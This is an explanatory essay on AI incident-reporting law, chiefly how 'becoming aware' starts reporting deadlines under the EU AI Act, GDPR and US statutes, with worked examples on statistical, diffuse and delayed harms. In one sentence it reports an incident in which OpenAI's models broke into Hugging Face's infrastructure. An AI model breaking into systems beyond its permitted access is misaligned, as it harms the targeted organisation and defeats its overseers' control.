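# When does an organisation become aware that its AI system caused harm?

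## Reporting duties that start with awareness, and harms that are hard to notice

Many laws require an organisation to tell a public authority when something it makes or runs has hurt people. A company that leaks personal data must notify the data-protection regulator, and a drug maker must pass on reports of serious side effects. A small but growing number of laws now place a similar duty on companies that build or use AI systems. The time allowed is short, from a day to about two weeks in most AI laws. This period usually starts when the organisation becomes aware of the event, however long ago it happened. Such a duty is an awareness-triggered duty.

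When legislators create a reporting duty, they define which events must be reported, such as a death or a data breach, what state of knowledge starts the reporting period, and how long that period lasts. Suppose an AI system injures someone on 3 March, the company that built it learns of the injury on 20 May, and the law allows 15 days to report it. The report is due on 4 June. The eleven weeks before 20 May do not count against the company, provided that it really did not know about the injury. A regulator may dispute that, so the deadline depends on the date of awareness, which is the day on which the law treats the organisation as aware. That day may be earlier than the day the organisation says it knew.

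According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), reporting under the EU's AI law is meant to warn authorities early, hold providers to account, let authorities correct problems in time, and build public trust. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that someone has to collect information about what happens after release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy lets some serious harm through.

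The Commission does not explain why it counts from awareness rather than from the event, but a likely reason is that a company cannot report a problem it does not know about. If a 72-hour clock ran from the event, a company that discovered a March leak in September would already have missed the deadline by half a year. Reporting the leak would then expose the company to a penalty it might avoid by staying silent. Counting from awareness removes that incentive, because a company that finds a problem late can still report it on time.

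When a reporting deadline runs from awareness, its start depends on what the organisation notices, and the organisation is the party with the most to lose from a report. If it notices few harms, it has little to report and misses no deadline. This hardly matters when a boiler bursts, because injured people, ambulance crews and journalists will make sure the manufacturer hears about it, but it matters much more when the victims themselves may not notice the harm.

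### Four kinds of harm

A *discrete harm* is a single event with an identifiable time, place and victim. For example, a warehouse robot fails to recognise a worker kneeling behind a pallet and breaks her leg. The warehouse operator knows within minutes, and the robot's maker probably knows within days.

A *diffuse harm* is spread over many people, each of whom may lose too little to notice or complain. For example, an energy supplier's chatbot might steer two million customers to a tariff that costs each of them three euros a year more than the one they would otherwise have picked. Together they would lose six million euros a year without any of them complaining to the supplier.

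A *statistical harm* appears as a raised rate in a group, but no single case can be attributed to the system. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool to decide which patients with chest pain can go home. Among 10,000 patients whom doctors assess with the tool, 60 have a heart attack within a month. Among 10,000 comparable patients assessed without it, 40 do. The relative risk (the first rate divided by the second) is 1.5. If the difference is not due to chance, the tool accounts for about 20 of the 60 heart attacks, but doctors cannot tell which ones.

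A *delayed harm* appears, or becomes recognisable, only long after the system acted. For example, a school authority uses a model to sort eleven-year-olds into academic and vocational tracks. The model underrates children who have changed schools often, and the damage shows in their earnings at thirty.

These kinds of harm overlap. The harm to the schoolchildren is statistical as well as delayed, since none of them can show which track a better model would have chosen. A scan-reading tool that misses one patient's tumour causes discrete harm, but it may take four years for anyone to find out.

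Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that databases built from news stories over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. For example, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such stories, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal US users or failed to discourage them. They found twelve entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three concerned safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They then used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations the twelve entries represented, which gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025. The range is very rough, but nearly all of it must come from the composite accounts, because six individual cases cannot add up to ten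 thousand.

### Trigger words and deadlines

The AI laws follow the pattern of older reporting rules. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the authorities. Regulators treat the organisation as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach occurred. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

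The EU AI Act places reporting duties on three kinds of organisation. Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the organisation that develops the system or supplies it under its own name. High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products or systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Article 26(5) applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses such a system in its own work. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. A voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how those providers can comply. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of frontier models, the American term for much the same group of models.

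| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 73 | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Art. 26(5) | Deployer has identified a serious incident | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
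| EU AI Act, Art. 55(1)(c) | No separate trigger | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Operating, for signatories |
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
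| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developer determines that an incident occurred (governor's summary) | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
| GDPR, Art. 33 | Organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | In force |
| SEC cyber-incident rule | Company determines that the incident is material | 4 business days | In force |

For general-purpose models, the Code sets reporting deadlines in days, but the Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay", so a provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline. In the US, California's law makes large developers disclose their risk assessments and, separately, report critical safety incidents. Merken and Scarcella's explainer covers only the first of these duties, but they are right that there is no equivalent federal law. A US company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear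 duty to publish it if the behaviour has caused no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

The wording of the trigger also affects when a reporting deadline starts. A company can become aware of an incident involuntarily, for example when a customer calls. But it *determines* that an incident is material only when someone inside reaches that conclusion, and the company has some control over when that happens. To prevent stalling, the SEC requires companies to decide on materiality without unreasonable delay after they discover the incident. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but if the 72 hours start only at a determination, a slow investigation could cancel out the difference.

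The full text of *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days are the outer limit. If time is short, the provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

### What counts as a serious incident

Everything in Article 73 depends on the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

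- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes in order to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious damage to property or to the environment.

Article 73 requires a report only after one of the four outcomes has happened, so it does not cover near misses. The Commission's draft gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but a provider that sees its system's accuracy collapse does not have to report it until one of those outcomes follows.

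Discrete harms fit this definition easily. The worker's broken leg falls under (a). If a control system wrecks a substation that takes years to replace, the disruption falls under (b), but a blackout that engineers fix by evening does not, because the disruption must be irreversible.

Statistical harm fits (a) badly. Under the draft's causal test, an incident caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the incident. If the tool caused 20 of the 60 heart attacks among the chest-pain patients, the chance that it caused any particular one is about one in three. That is too low to meet the test, so a provider that reviewed the files case by case would find nothing to report in any of the 60, even though the tool had harmed about 20 people.

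Outcome (c) of the definition covers harm that exists only as a statistical pattern, if the pattern breaks a law protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission gives as examples a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. Frequent misidentification can't be seen in a single case, only by comparing error rates for several groups. Deciding whether the pattern breaks the law then takes a legal judgement as well as a statistical one, and a provider may be slow to reach either.

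Because outcome (c) lacks the word "serious", the Commission's draft then narrows it by counting only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Its stated reason is that authorities would otherwise receive reports they need not act on. That is a fair worry, but the restriction is hard to reconcile with the draft's own example of indirect causation, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person and a lender then turns them down. On the large-scale reading, that case is presumably not reportable until there are enough others like it, and the draft leaves open how many.

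Providers of AI medical devices have to report only outcome (c) under Article 73, because medical-device law already governs reports of injuries. The same limit applies to listed high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and the draft applies it to much of critical infrastructure and finance. The chest-pain tool would very likely be a medical device, so heart attacks linked to it would be reported to the device regulators, if anywhere, and only discrimination in how it treated patients would be reportable under the AI Act. In these sectors, the AI Act's own reporting duty therefore covers only the outcome that providers are least likely to learn about from a telephone call.

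Small losses spread across many people mostly fall outside the draft's reporting duty. The three euros that each energy customer loses are not damage to property under the draft. Its test is whether the damage stops someone from using a thing for its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A footnote advises weighing scale, scope and monetary value when judging seriousness, which might let a provider add many small losses together, but the property section does not discuss this.

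Article 73(3) provides one other route, for a "widespread infringement", which is an unlawful act or omission that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the draft's interpretation, the infringement must also qualify as a serious incident, so an overpriced tariff that breaches no relevant law is still not covered. Providers have two days to report a widespread infringement, the shortest deadline in the Act. The same deadline applies to the destruction of critical infrastructure, such as a power station, which is much easier to notice. An unlawful practice with small effects spread across several countries could take months of analysis to recognise.

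Legally, the duty to report can still apply when harm is delayed. Article 3(49) sets no limit on the time between the system's action and the harm, and the reporting period starts only when the provider becomes aware. If the thirty-year-olds' lost earnings amounted to a breach of equal-treatment law, a provider that became aware two decades later would still have 15 days to report it. By then, however, the provider might no longer exist or have the records.

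The American statutes are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues describe both as covering only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of frontier developers. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, "arising from a single incident". The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up across thousands of separate conversations, however large the total.

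### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted a flexible start that depended on the standards being ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

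The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including the deployer's duty in Article 26(5), which is in Section 3. The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73, which is part of Chapter IX and is not postponed. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with a list of exceptions that does not include Chapter IX. Read literally, this means the Article 73 duty has applied since that date.

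Article 73 applies to almost nobody while Section 1 is postponed, because it binds providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in that section. Even if Article 6 describes a class of systems before it has legal effect, the transitional rule in Article 111(2), set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, largely exempts those systems. Under that rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems that reach the market before the Chapter III dates only if their design changes significantly from those dates on. This covers every high-risk system on sale in December 2026. Neither provision mentions Article 73, so this is an inference from how the Act fits together, but a strong one. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the law the same way in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial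 intelligence*, which gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start of incident reporting.

Article 111(2) will still matter after those dates. If one unit was lawfully on the market in time, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2025 could therefore remain outside Article 73 indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Software changes often, so the exemption may cover fewer systems than it appears to, depending on what regulators accept as a significant change. But the systems that stay exempt will be the old and stable ones, which have the longest records of decisions, and a statistical or delayed harm would be easiest to find in those records.

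For general-purpose models, by contrast, Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is using these rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and where these affected the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider that the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, was reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. One weak point is that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. The Commission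 leaves it to the Code and to separate guidelines to connect the two.

The AI-specific reporting duties in force in the EU and California in December 2026 apply to developers of the largest models, and New York is about to follow. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. Companies that sell hiring, lending or benefits software in Europe have no such duty yet, although their products are the most likely to cause harm that appears as a pattern across many cases.

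The guidance on Article 73 is also unsettled. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. A draft came out on 26 September 2025, and the consultation closed on 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, writing after the Omnibus, still lists the document as a draft, and it is safest to treat it as one. The draft has blanks where examples should go, and it does not yet explain how Article 73 fits with several other reporting laws. Latvijas Banka lists the moment when a provider becomes aware among the draft's subjects, but the draft repeats the phrase "becomes aware" alongside each deadline without defining it.

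## How sure an organisation must be before it counts as aware

An AI provider cannot tell how much evidence starts its 15-day reporting period unless "becomes aware" is defined. Older reporting rules set very different thresholds. Under some, a suspicion is enough, while others let the organisation wait until it has investigated and reached a conclusion.

### Five standards of certainty

*Suspicion* is the weakest standard. Banks in many countries must report a transaction if they suspect money laundering. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the English Court of Appeal held that people suspect something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough.

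A *reasonable possibility* requires some evidence that other people could examine. Under EU medical-device law, a manufacturer must report a serious incident once it has established that its device caused the incident, or that a causal link is "reasonably possible".

US consumer product law requires a little more certainty. A company must report when it obtains *information which reasonably supports the conclusion* that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The company need not have drawn that conclusion itself, as long as a reasonable person could draw it from the information. It must report within 24 hours of obtaining such information, although the regulator normally allows up to ten working days to investigate first.

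EU data-breach law requires a *reasonable degree of certainty* that a breach happened. The organisation need not yet know how it happened or how many people it affected.

The highest standard is an *established finding*, which means someone has finished the investigation, ruled out the main alternatives and recorded a conclusion. The SEC's cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to determine whether an incident is material, comes closest.

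Suppose a company sells an electric heater whose plug may be faulty:

| Standard | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A customer writes that the plug smelled of burning | A manager has a bad feeling about the new plug supplier |
| Reasonable possibility | A customer returns a heater with a scorched plug, though old house wiring could also explain it | The letter about the smell |
| Information which reasonably supports the conclusion | Three scorched plugs arrive from three homes, all from one batch | The single plug from the house with old wiring |
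| Reasonable degree of certainty | The company tests more heaters from the batch and their plugs overheat | The three scorched plugs, before any test |
| Established finding | Engineers trace the fault to a loose contact, rule out other causes and sign a report | The test result, while the cause is unknown |

No legislator designed these standards as a single scale, and the middle ones overlap. A US regulator might well expect a report after one scorched plug, because the possible harm is a house fire. The standards also apply to different questions, since the data-breach standard is about whether an event happened and the medical-device standard is about what caused it.

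### The data-breach standard in detail

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection regulators. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) treat a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that knows someone broke into its network, but not whether the intruder reached any personal data, is therefore not yet aware.

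After a tip from a customer or a journalist, or an alarm from its own systems, the controller gets "a short period of investigation", during which it does not count as aware. The investigation should start as soon as possible and need only establish whether a breach took place. The EDPB expects it to finish soon after the first alert in most cases. If the controller delays acting on a tip and the breach turns out to be real, the regulator can treat the delay as a failure to notify. The guidelines also require controllers to have systems that detect breaches promptly, which brings the standard close to constructive knowledge.

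The EDPB illustrates the test with five cases:

- A stranger accidentally receives a customer's data and sends the controller proof. The controller is aware at once.
- The controller detects a possible intrusion, checks its systems and confirms that the intruder compromised personal data. It is aware when it has confirmed this.
- A criminal demands a ransom after hacking the controller. The controller is aware once it has checked its systems and confirmed the attack.
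- A customer receives an email from someone impersonating the controller, containing real details of how the customer uses its service. The controller is aware only after a short investigation finds an intrusion and evidence of unauthorised access.
- An employee loses a USB stick holding unencrypted personal data. The controller is aware when it realises that the stick is missing.

In the USB case, the controller may never find out whether anyone read the data. The EDPB points out that losing the data is itself a breach, so the loss, which the controller can observe, is enough to trigger the duty to notify.

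Once aware, the controller has 72 hours to assess the risk to the people affected and notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put their rights and freedoms at risk. So the controller must be fairly sure that the breach happened, but it needs much less evidence that the breach will hurt anyone. Interpreting a companion set of EDPB guidelines, the law-firm blog Practical Privacy warns that companies probably cannot gain time by waiting for a full risk assessment. The assessment can also change. If an employee loses a securely encrypted phone and the company has a backup, the company need not report the loss, but it may have to if it later learns that someone has the encryption key.

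Article 33(4) of the GDPR lets the controller report in phases. The first notification can contain approximate numbers and a statement that more information will follow. If a USB stick reported missing is later found in the office, the controller tells the regulator and asks it to amend the record. The EDPB states that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. A controller may also combine several breaches in one report, even if this takes longer than 72 hours, provided that they happened in quick succession and in the same way, and involved the same type of data.

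The guidelines do not say how long the "short" investigation may last. Tavares's consultation reply, *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, called "aware" a bit vague and asked what "short" meant and whether a line in the incident report would be enough to prove the date of awareness. The EDPB had opened the consultation only on breaches at companies outside the EU, and the final version leaves "short" undefined. US product law is clearer because it gives a figure, ten working days.

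### Booking.com and the 72 hours

The Dutch data-protection authority applied the standard to the travel site Booking.com. In December 2018, criminals phoned hotels and pretended to work for Booking.com. They wanted the usernames, passwords and two-factor codes for the hotels' accounts on the site (WSGR Data Advisor, 2021). They got these from employees of 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and obtained the details of 4,109 guests, according to the authority's announcement, *Fine Booking.com for late notification of data breach* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). They also obtained 283 credit card numbers, 97 of them with security codes, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

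| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Criminals gain access to guests' data |
| 13 January 2019 | Booking.com learns of the breach |
| 16 January 2019 | The 72 hours end |
| 4 February 2019 | Booking.com tells the affected guests |
| 7 February 2019 | Booking.com tells the Dutch authority |
| 10 December 2020 | The authority makes its final decision |
| 31 March 2021 | The authority announces a fine of €475,000 |

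The dates of awareness and notification come from the law firm Hunton, and the date of the decision comes from the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*. Booking.com reported the breach 25 days after the date of awareness, 22 days late. The authority fined it only for the delay and did not hold it responsible for the breach. The maximum fine for late notification is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so this fine was small for a company of Booking.com's size.

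The case depends on when Booking.com became aware. If it had become aware on 4 February, the day it told its guests, its report on 7 February would have been on time or very nearly so. The Record reported that Booking.com admitted the failure and did not dispute the fine, so no court had reason to decide whether 13 January was the correct date of awareness. The Irish regulator's decision against Twitter, from the same month, is better known, but the main dispute there was about whose knowledge counted.

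Cautious companies will probably act before they reach the EDPB's standard of reasonable certainty. JD Supra advises companies to record the date they first find facts that "confirm or suggest" a breach. Facts that only suggest a breach fall well short of reasonable certainty, but a regulator looking back may still treat that date as when the company became aware.

### The proposal to change Article 33

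In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's notification rule. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator, and would have to do so only if a breach is "likely to result in a high risk" to people (LexBlog, 2025). The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcome both changes in *Digital Omnibus*, saying that they would greatly reduce the burden on organisations without weakening the protection of personal data. The Commission also wanted a common template for notifications, and the EDPB has since adopted one, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*.

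The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It supports a 96-hour deadline and would also change which breaches controllers must notify, but its position has no legal effect yet (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). Negotiations with the Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Parliament's two lead committees published a joint draft in June (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), and the privacy group noyb has since analysed more than a thousand amendments on the GDPR and online privacy in its *Ranking*. Work in the Parliament has paused because of a split in its largest group, the EPP, according to the Swedish business federation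 Svenskt Näringsliv in *Digital Omnibus*. The 72-hour deadline and the lower notification threshold therefore still apply in December 2026.

The extra day would matter little in a case like Booking.com's, where the report would still have been 21 days late. The higher threshold matters more. Controllers must already tell people about a breach likely to put them at high risk, so the regulator would hear of roughly the same breaches as the victims. Suppose fifty small shops use the same faulty plug-in and each leaks a few hundred email addresses. Today the regulator might receive fifty reports and notice the plug-in. Under the proposal, it might receive none if no single leak is high-risk. The regulators are probably right that the victims of any single leak would lose little protection, but patterns across many small leaks would become harder to spot.

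### A drift has no moment of discovery

The EDPB's standard works because a data breach is a yes-or-no fact. An investigator can usually find out from the access logs whether the criminals opened the guests' records. A gradual change in a system's behaviour is much harder to confirm.

Suppose a company sells a hiring model and receives monthly figures from a large customer. Every month, 5,000 people under 50 and 500 people aged 50 or over apply for jobs. The model rejects 60% of the younger applicants throughout, but its rejection rate for the older ones creeps up:

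| Month | Older applicants rejected, out of 500 | Rejection rate | Chance of a gap at least this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 301 | 60.2% | 93% |
| February | 309 | 61.8% | 43% |
| March | 314 | 62.8% | 22% |
| April | 324 | 64.8% | 4% |
| May | 329 | 65.8% | 1% |
| June | 341 | 68.2% | 0.03% |

The last column comes from a standard test for comparing two proportions. It gives the probability of seeing such a gap between the age groups in that month if both had the same underlying rejection rate. By the end of June, the model has rejected 118 more older applicants than it would have at a constant rejection rate of 60%.

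The date on which the company became aware depends on how sure it must be. An analyst who sees the second rise in a row at the end of March might suspect a problem. The April figure makes a real gap a reasonable possibility, and the May figure reasonably supports the conclusion that there is one. By the end of June the company can be reasonably certain. If it then commissions an audit, it might have an established finding at the end of September. With 15 days to report, its deadline would be 15 April under the weakest standard and 15 October under the strongest. Another analyst could defend different dates for each standard in between.

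Even in June, the company is certain only that the gap is not due to chance. The older applicants may have started applying for jobs that suit them less well, in which case the model might not be at fault. Even if the model caused the gap, the gap may not break equal-treatment law, and it must do so to count as a serious incident under outcome (c) of the AI Act's definition.

The EDPB's investigation period does not help much here. The evidence of a suspected breach usually already exists, and a week of work may be enough to find it. The hiring company can check its calculations in a day, but its confidence that the gap is real grows mainly as new applicants arrive, and the model is rejecting too many of them as well. Investigating from March to June would take far longer than the EDPB would call short, but stopping in April would leave the company with much less than reasonable certainty.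 Combining similar breaches in one report does not solve the problem either, because each of those breaches is reportable by itself, whereas nobody can say which 118 of the company's rejections were the extra ones.

A regulator who can see all six months of results may also be tempted to choose too early a date. By July the table shows that the rise began in February, but in February the gap was small enough that luck alone would produce one at least as large 43% of the time. In the Booking.com case the authority could point to the day the company learned of the breach, but the hiring company's records contain no such day.

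The contrast is not perfect, because intruders can spend months inside a network and investigators sometimes never establish what they took. But the intruders still either copied a file on a particular day or did not copy it at all. For a drift, someone has to decide how large a gap matters and how much evidence is enough. A regulator could do this in advance, much as the EDPB did with the lost USB stick, by making a gap of a stated size the reportable fact. The company would then know on which day the gap reached that size, although whether and when it had to report would depend on the size the regulator chose.

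### Low standard or high standard

The main advantage of a low standard is an earlier warning. Of the 118 extra rejections, 70 fell in May and June. A report at the end of April could have prevented most of the harm if someone had acted on it immediately, whereas a company that waited for reasonable certainty would have reported after all the harm had happened. A low standard also leaves the company less room to stall.

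Early reports will often be wrong, but the company can correct them. Under the GDPR it can amend or withdraw a notification without penalty. In the United States, a company that reports a product to the consumer regulator can deny in the same report that the product is defective.

To catch the April figure, providers would have to report every gap that had less than about a 5% chance of arising by luck. That rule would produce so many false alarms that the regulator would soon stop reading the reports. A provider that checks ten groups every month makes 120 comparisons a year for each customer. Even if its model treats everyone alike, about six of those comparisons will cross the threshold by chance. A provider with 200 customers would therefore send about 1,200 false alarms a year.

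The proposed change to Article 33 would raise the level of *risk* at which controllers must notify, but would not change how *certain* they must be. It therefore doesn't support a high standard of certainty, even though regulators want fewer notifications. An AI regulator could similarly ask for early, uncertain reports of only the most serious harms. This would work well for a model that may be causing heart attacks, but less well for small losses spread over millions of people, which any severity threshold is likely to exclude.

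Companies also have good reason to worry about their reputation. The EDPB can promise that a regulator will not punish a false alarm, but it cannot stop customers and journalists from criticising the company or rejected applicants from suing it. If a newspaper reveals that the hiring company reported itself for possible age discrimination and the suspicion proves wrong, few readers will see the correction. Keeping the first report confidential would reduce this risk. The GDPR already makes a similar distinction, since controllers must report some breaches to the regulator that are not serious enough to require telling the people affected.

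Keeping reports confidential would not entirely remove the burden of reporting. A company could avoid reporting a drift in rejection rates by age if it stopped calculating those rates, an option it doesn't have with an injury such as a broken leg. A low standard that makes every worrying figure reportable gives the company a reason to stop calculating them, unless the law also requires it to check for such drifts.

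## Whose knowledge counts as the organisation's knowledge

In the hiring example, a single analyst watched the rejection rates. In a real company, the customer's complaints, the monthly figures and the lawyers' advice would probably reach different people on different days, so the date of awareness depends on whose knowledge the law counts. Lawyers call a rule that decides this a rule of attribution, and existing reporting laws use at least four such rules.

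### Four rules of attribution

Under US medical-device law, a manufacturer becomes aware of an ordinary reportable event when any of its employees does, according to the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does FDA define the terms used in this part?*. The employee only needs to have acquired information that reasonably suggests such an event. The information can come from any source, and the manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. For example, the 30 days would start when a surgeon tells one of the manufacturer's salesmen over dinner that its pump may have failed and killed a patient.

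In other situations, the same regulation limits whose knowledge counts. In a hospital, only the knowledge of medical personnel does. Manufacturers must also report within five working days any event that calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. For these reports, the only employees whose knowledge counts are those who supervise regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job includes collecting reports of harm. They may learn of the problem from a trend analysis as well as from a single case, so this is one of the few awareness rules that clearly allow for statistical harm. The group is probably narrower because a salesman who can tell that a patient died can't tell that a whole product line needs fixing.

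Under US consumer product law, a company has obtained information once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its significance (16 CFR 1115.14). The regulator normally allows at most five working days for the information to get from that employee to the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting. The company knows as soon as the chief executive does. 16 CFR 1115.11 adds constructive knowledge, which means the regulator assumes that the company knows what it would have known if it had checked its complaints with due care.

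The most demanding approach is to add up what different employees know. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the Bank of New England did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved that instruction and upheld the conviction. It reasoned that large companies split their work into small pieces, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what the employees working on each piece know. There was also evidence that individual tellers understood the rule, so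 the prosecution may not have needed to combine employees' knowledge.

Other courts have been wary of adding together what different employees know. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a different appeals court refused to let the government prove a knowing fraud that way from several employees' innocent knowledge. That objection is weaker for a reporting deadline, because a company can miss one without defrauding anybody.

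Suppose the company behind the chest-pain tool has 15 days to report. On Monday 2 March 2026, a support agent logs a call about a patient who had a heart attack after being sent home. This happens with any tool, so the call alone is weak evidence that the tool was at fault. On 4 March, an engineer finds that an update has been misreading patients' ages at some hospitals, but doesn't know of anyone who was harmed. On 9 March, an analyst reads both entries and sees that they concern the same hospital. The head of compliance hears about it on 30 March.

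| Rule | Date of awareness | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Add up what all employees know | 4 March | 19 March |
| Any single employee | 9 March | 24 March |
| Five working days for the news to travel | 16 March | 31 March |
| Only the head of compliance | 30 March | 14 April |

Combining what all employees know can never give a later date of awareness than counting what any one of them knows, because the combined knowledge includes each employee's. But it can be unfair, because the two entries that look connected in hindsight were two among perhaps thousands on 4 March. Counting only what the head of compliance knows is too lenient, since colleagues can delay the deadline by keeping quiet.

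None of the four rules handles statistical harm well. If reports of 60 heart attacks reach the company through 40 support agents, no agent has enough information to suspect a problem. The company as a whole has all 60 reports, but it also needs the rate of heart attacks among comparable patients assessed without the tool, and someone has to calculate whether 60 is more than that rate would predict. If no employee has done that calculation, the company doesn't have the result, even when everything its employees know is combined.

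### When the law does not name anyone

Article 73 of the EU AI Act refers to the provider or the deployer becoming aware, but does not specify which of their employees must be aware. Judges have dealt with similar gaps before. The best-known case in English-speaking countries outside the United States is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), decided by the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court. It is unusually relevant because it also concerned a duty to give notice once the company knew the relevant facts.

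New Zealand law required anyone who acquired at least 5% of a listed company to give notice as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they held that much. In 1990, two investment managers at Meridian, a fund company in Hong Kong, used money that Meridian managed to buy 49% of a New Zealand company. They hid the purchase from Meridian's board, and Meridian gave no notice. Meridian argued in its defence that it had not known about the holding.

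Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment, asked whose knowledge the legislature had meant to count, given the wording and purpose of this particular law. Its purpose was to tell the market quickly who was buying. He therefore held that the knowledge of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority counted as Meridian's, and that Meridian had broken the law. If only the board's knowledge counted, he pointed out, a company would benefit from having a board that monitored its investment managers as little as possible. But he did not want an employee's knowledge to count as the company's under every law. For example, a company that authorises an employee to drive a lorry is not automatically guilty of manslaughter if the employee kills someone by driving recklessly.

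EU courts do not have to follow the Privy Council, but its method suits Article 73. The Commission describes early warning as a purpose of that article, so the people whose knowledge counts should include those the provider has put in charge of running and monitoring the system, even if they tell no one else. However, a provider would learn whose knowledge counts only when a court decides, probably years after the deadline. A regulator could avoid this by listing the relevant roles in advance, as the US device rules do.

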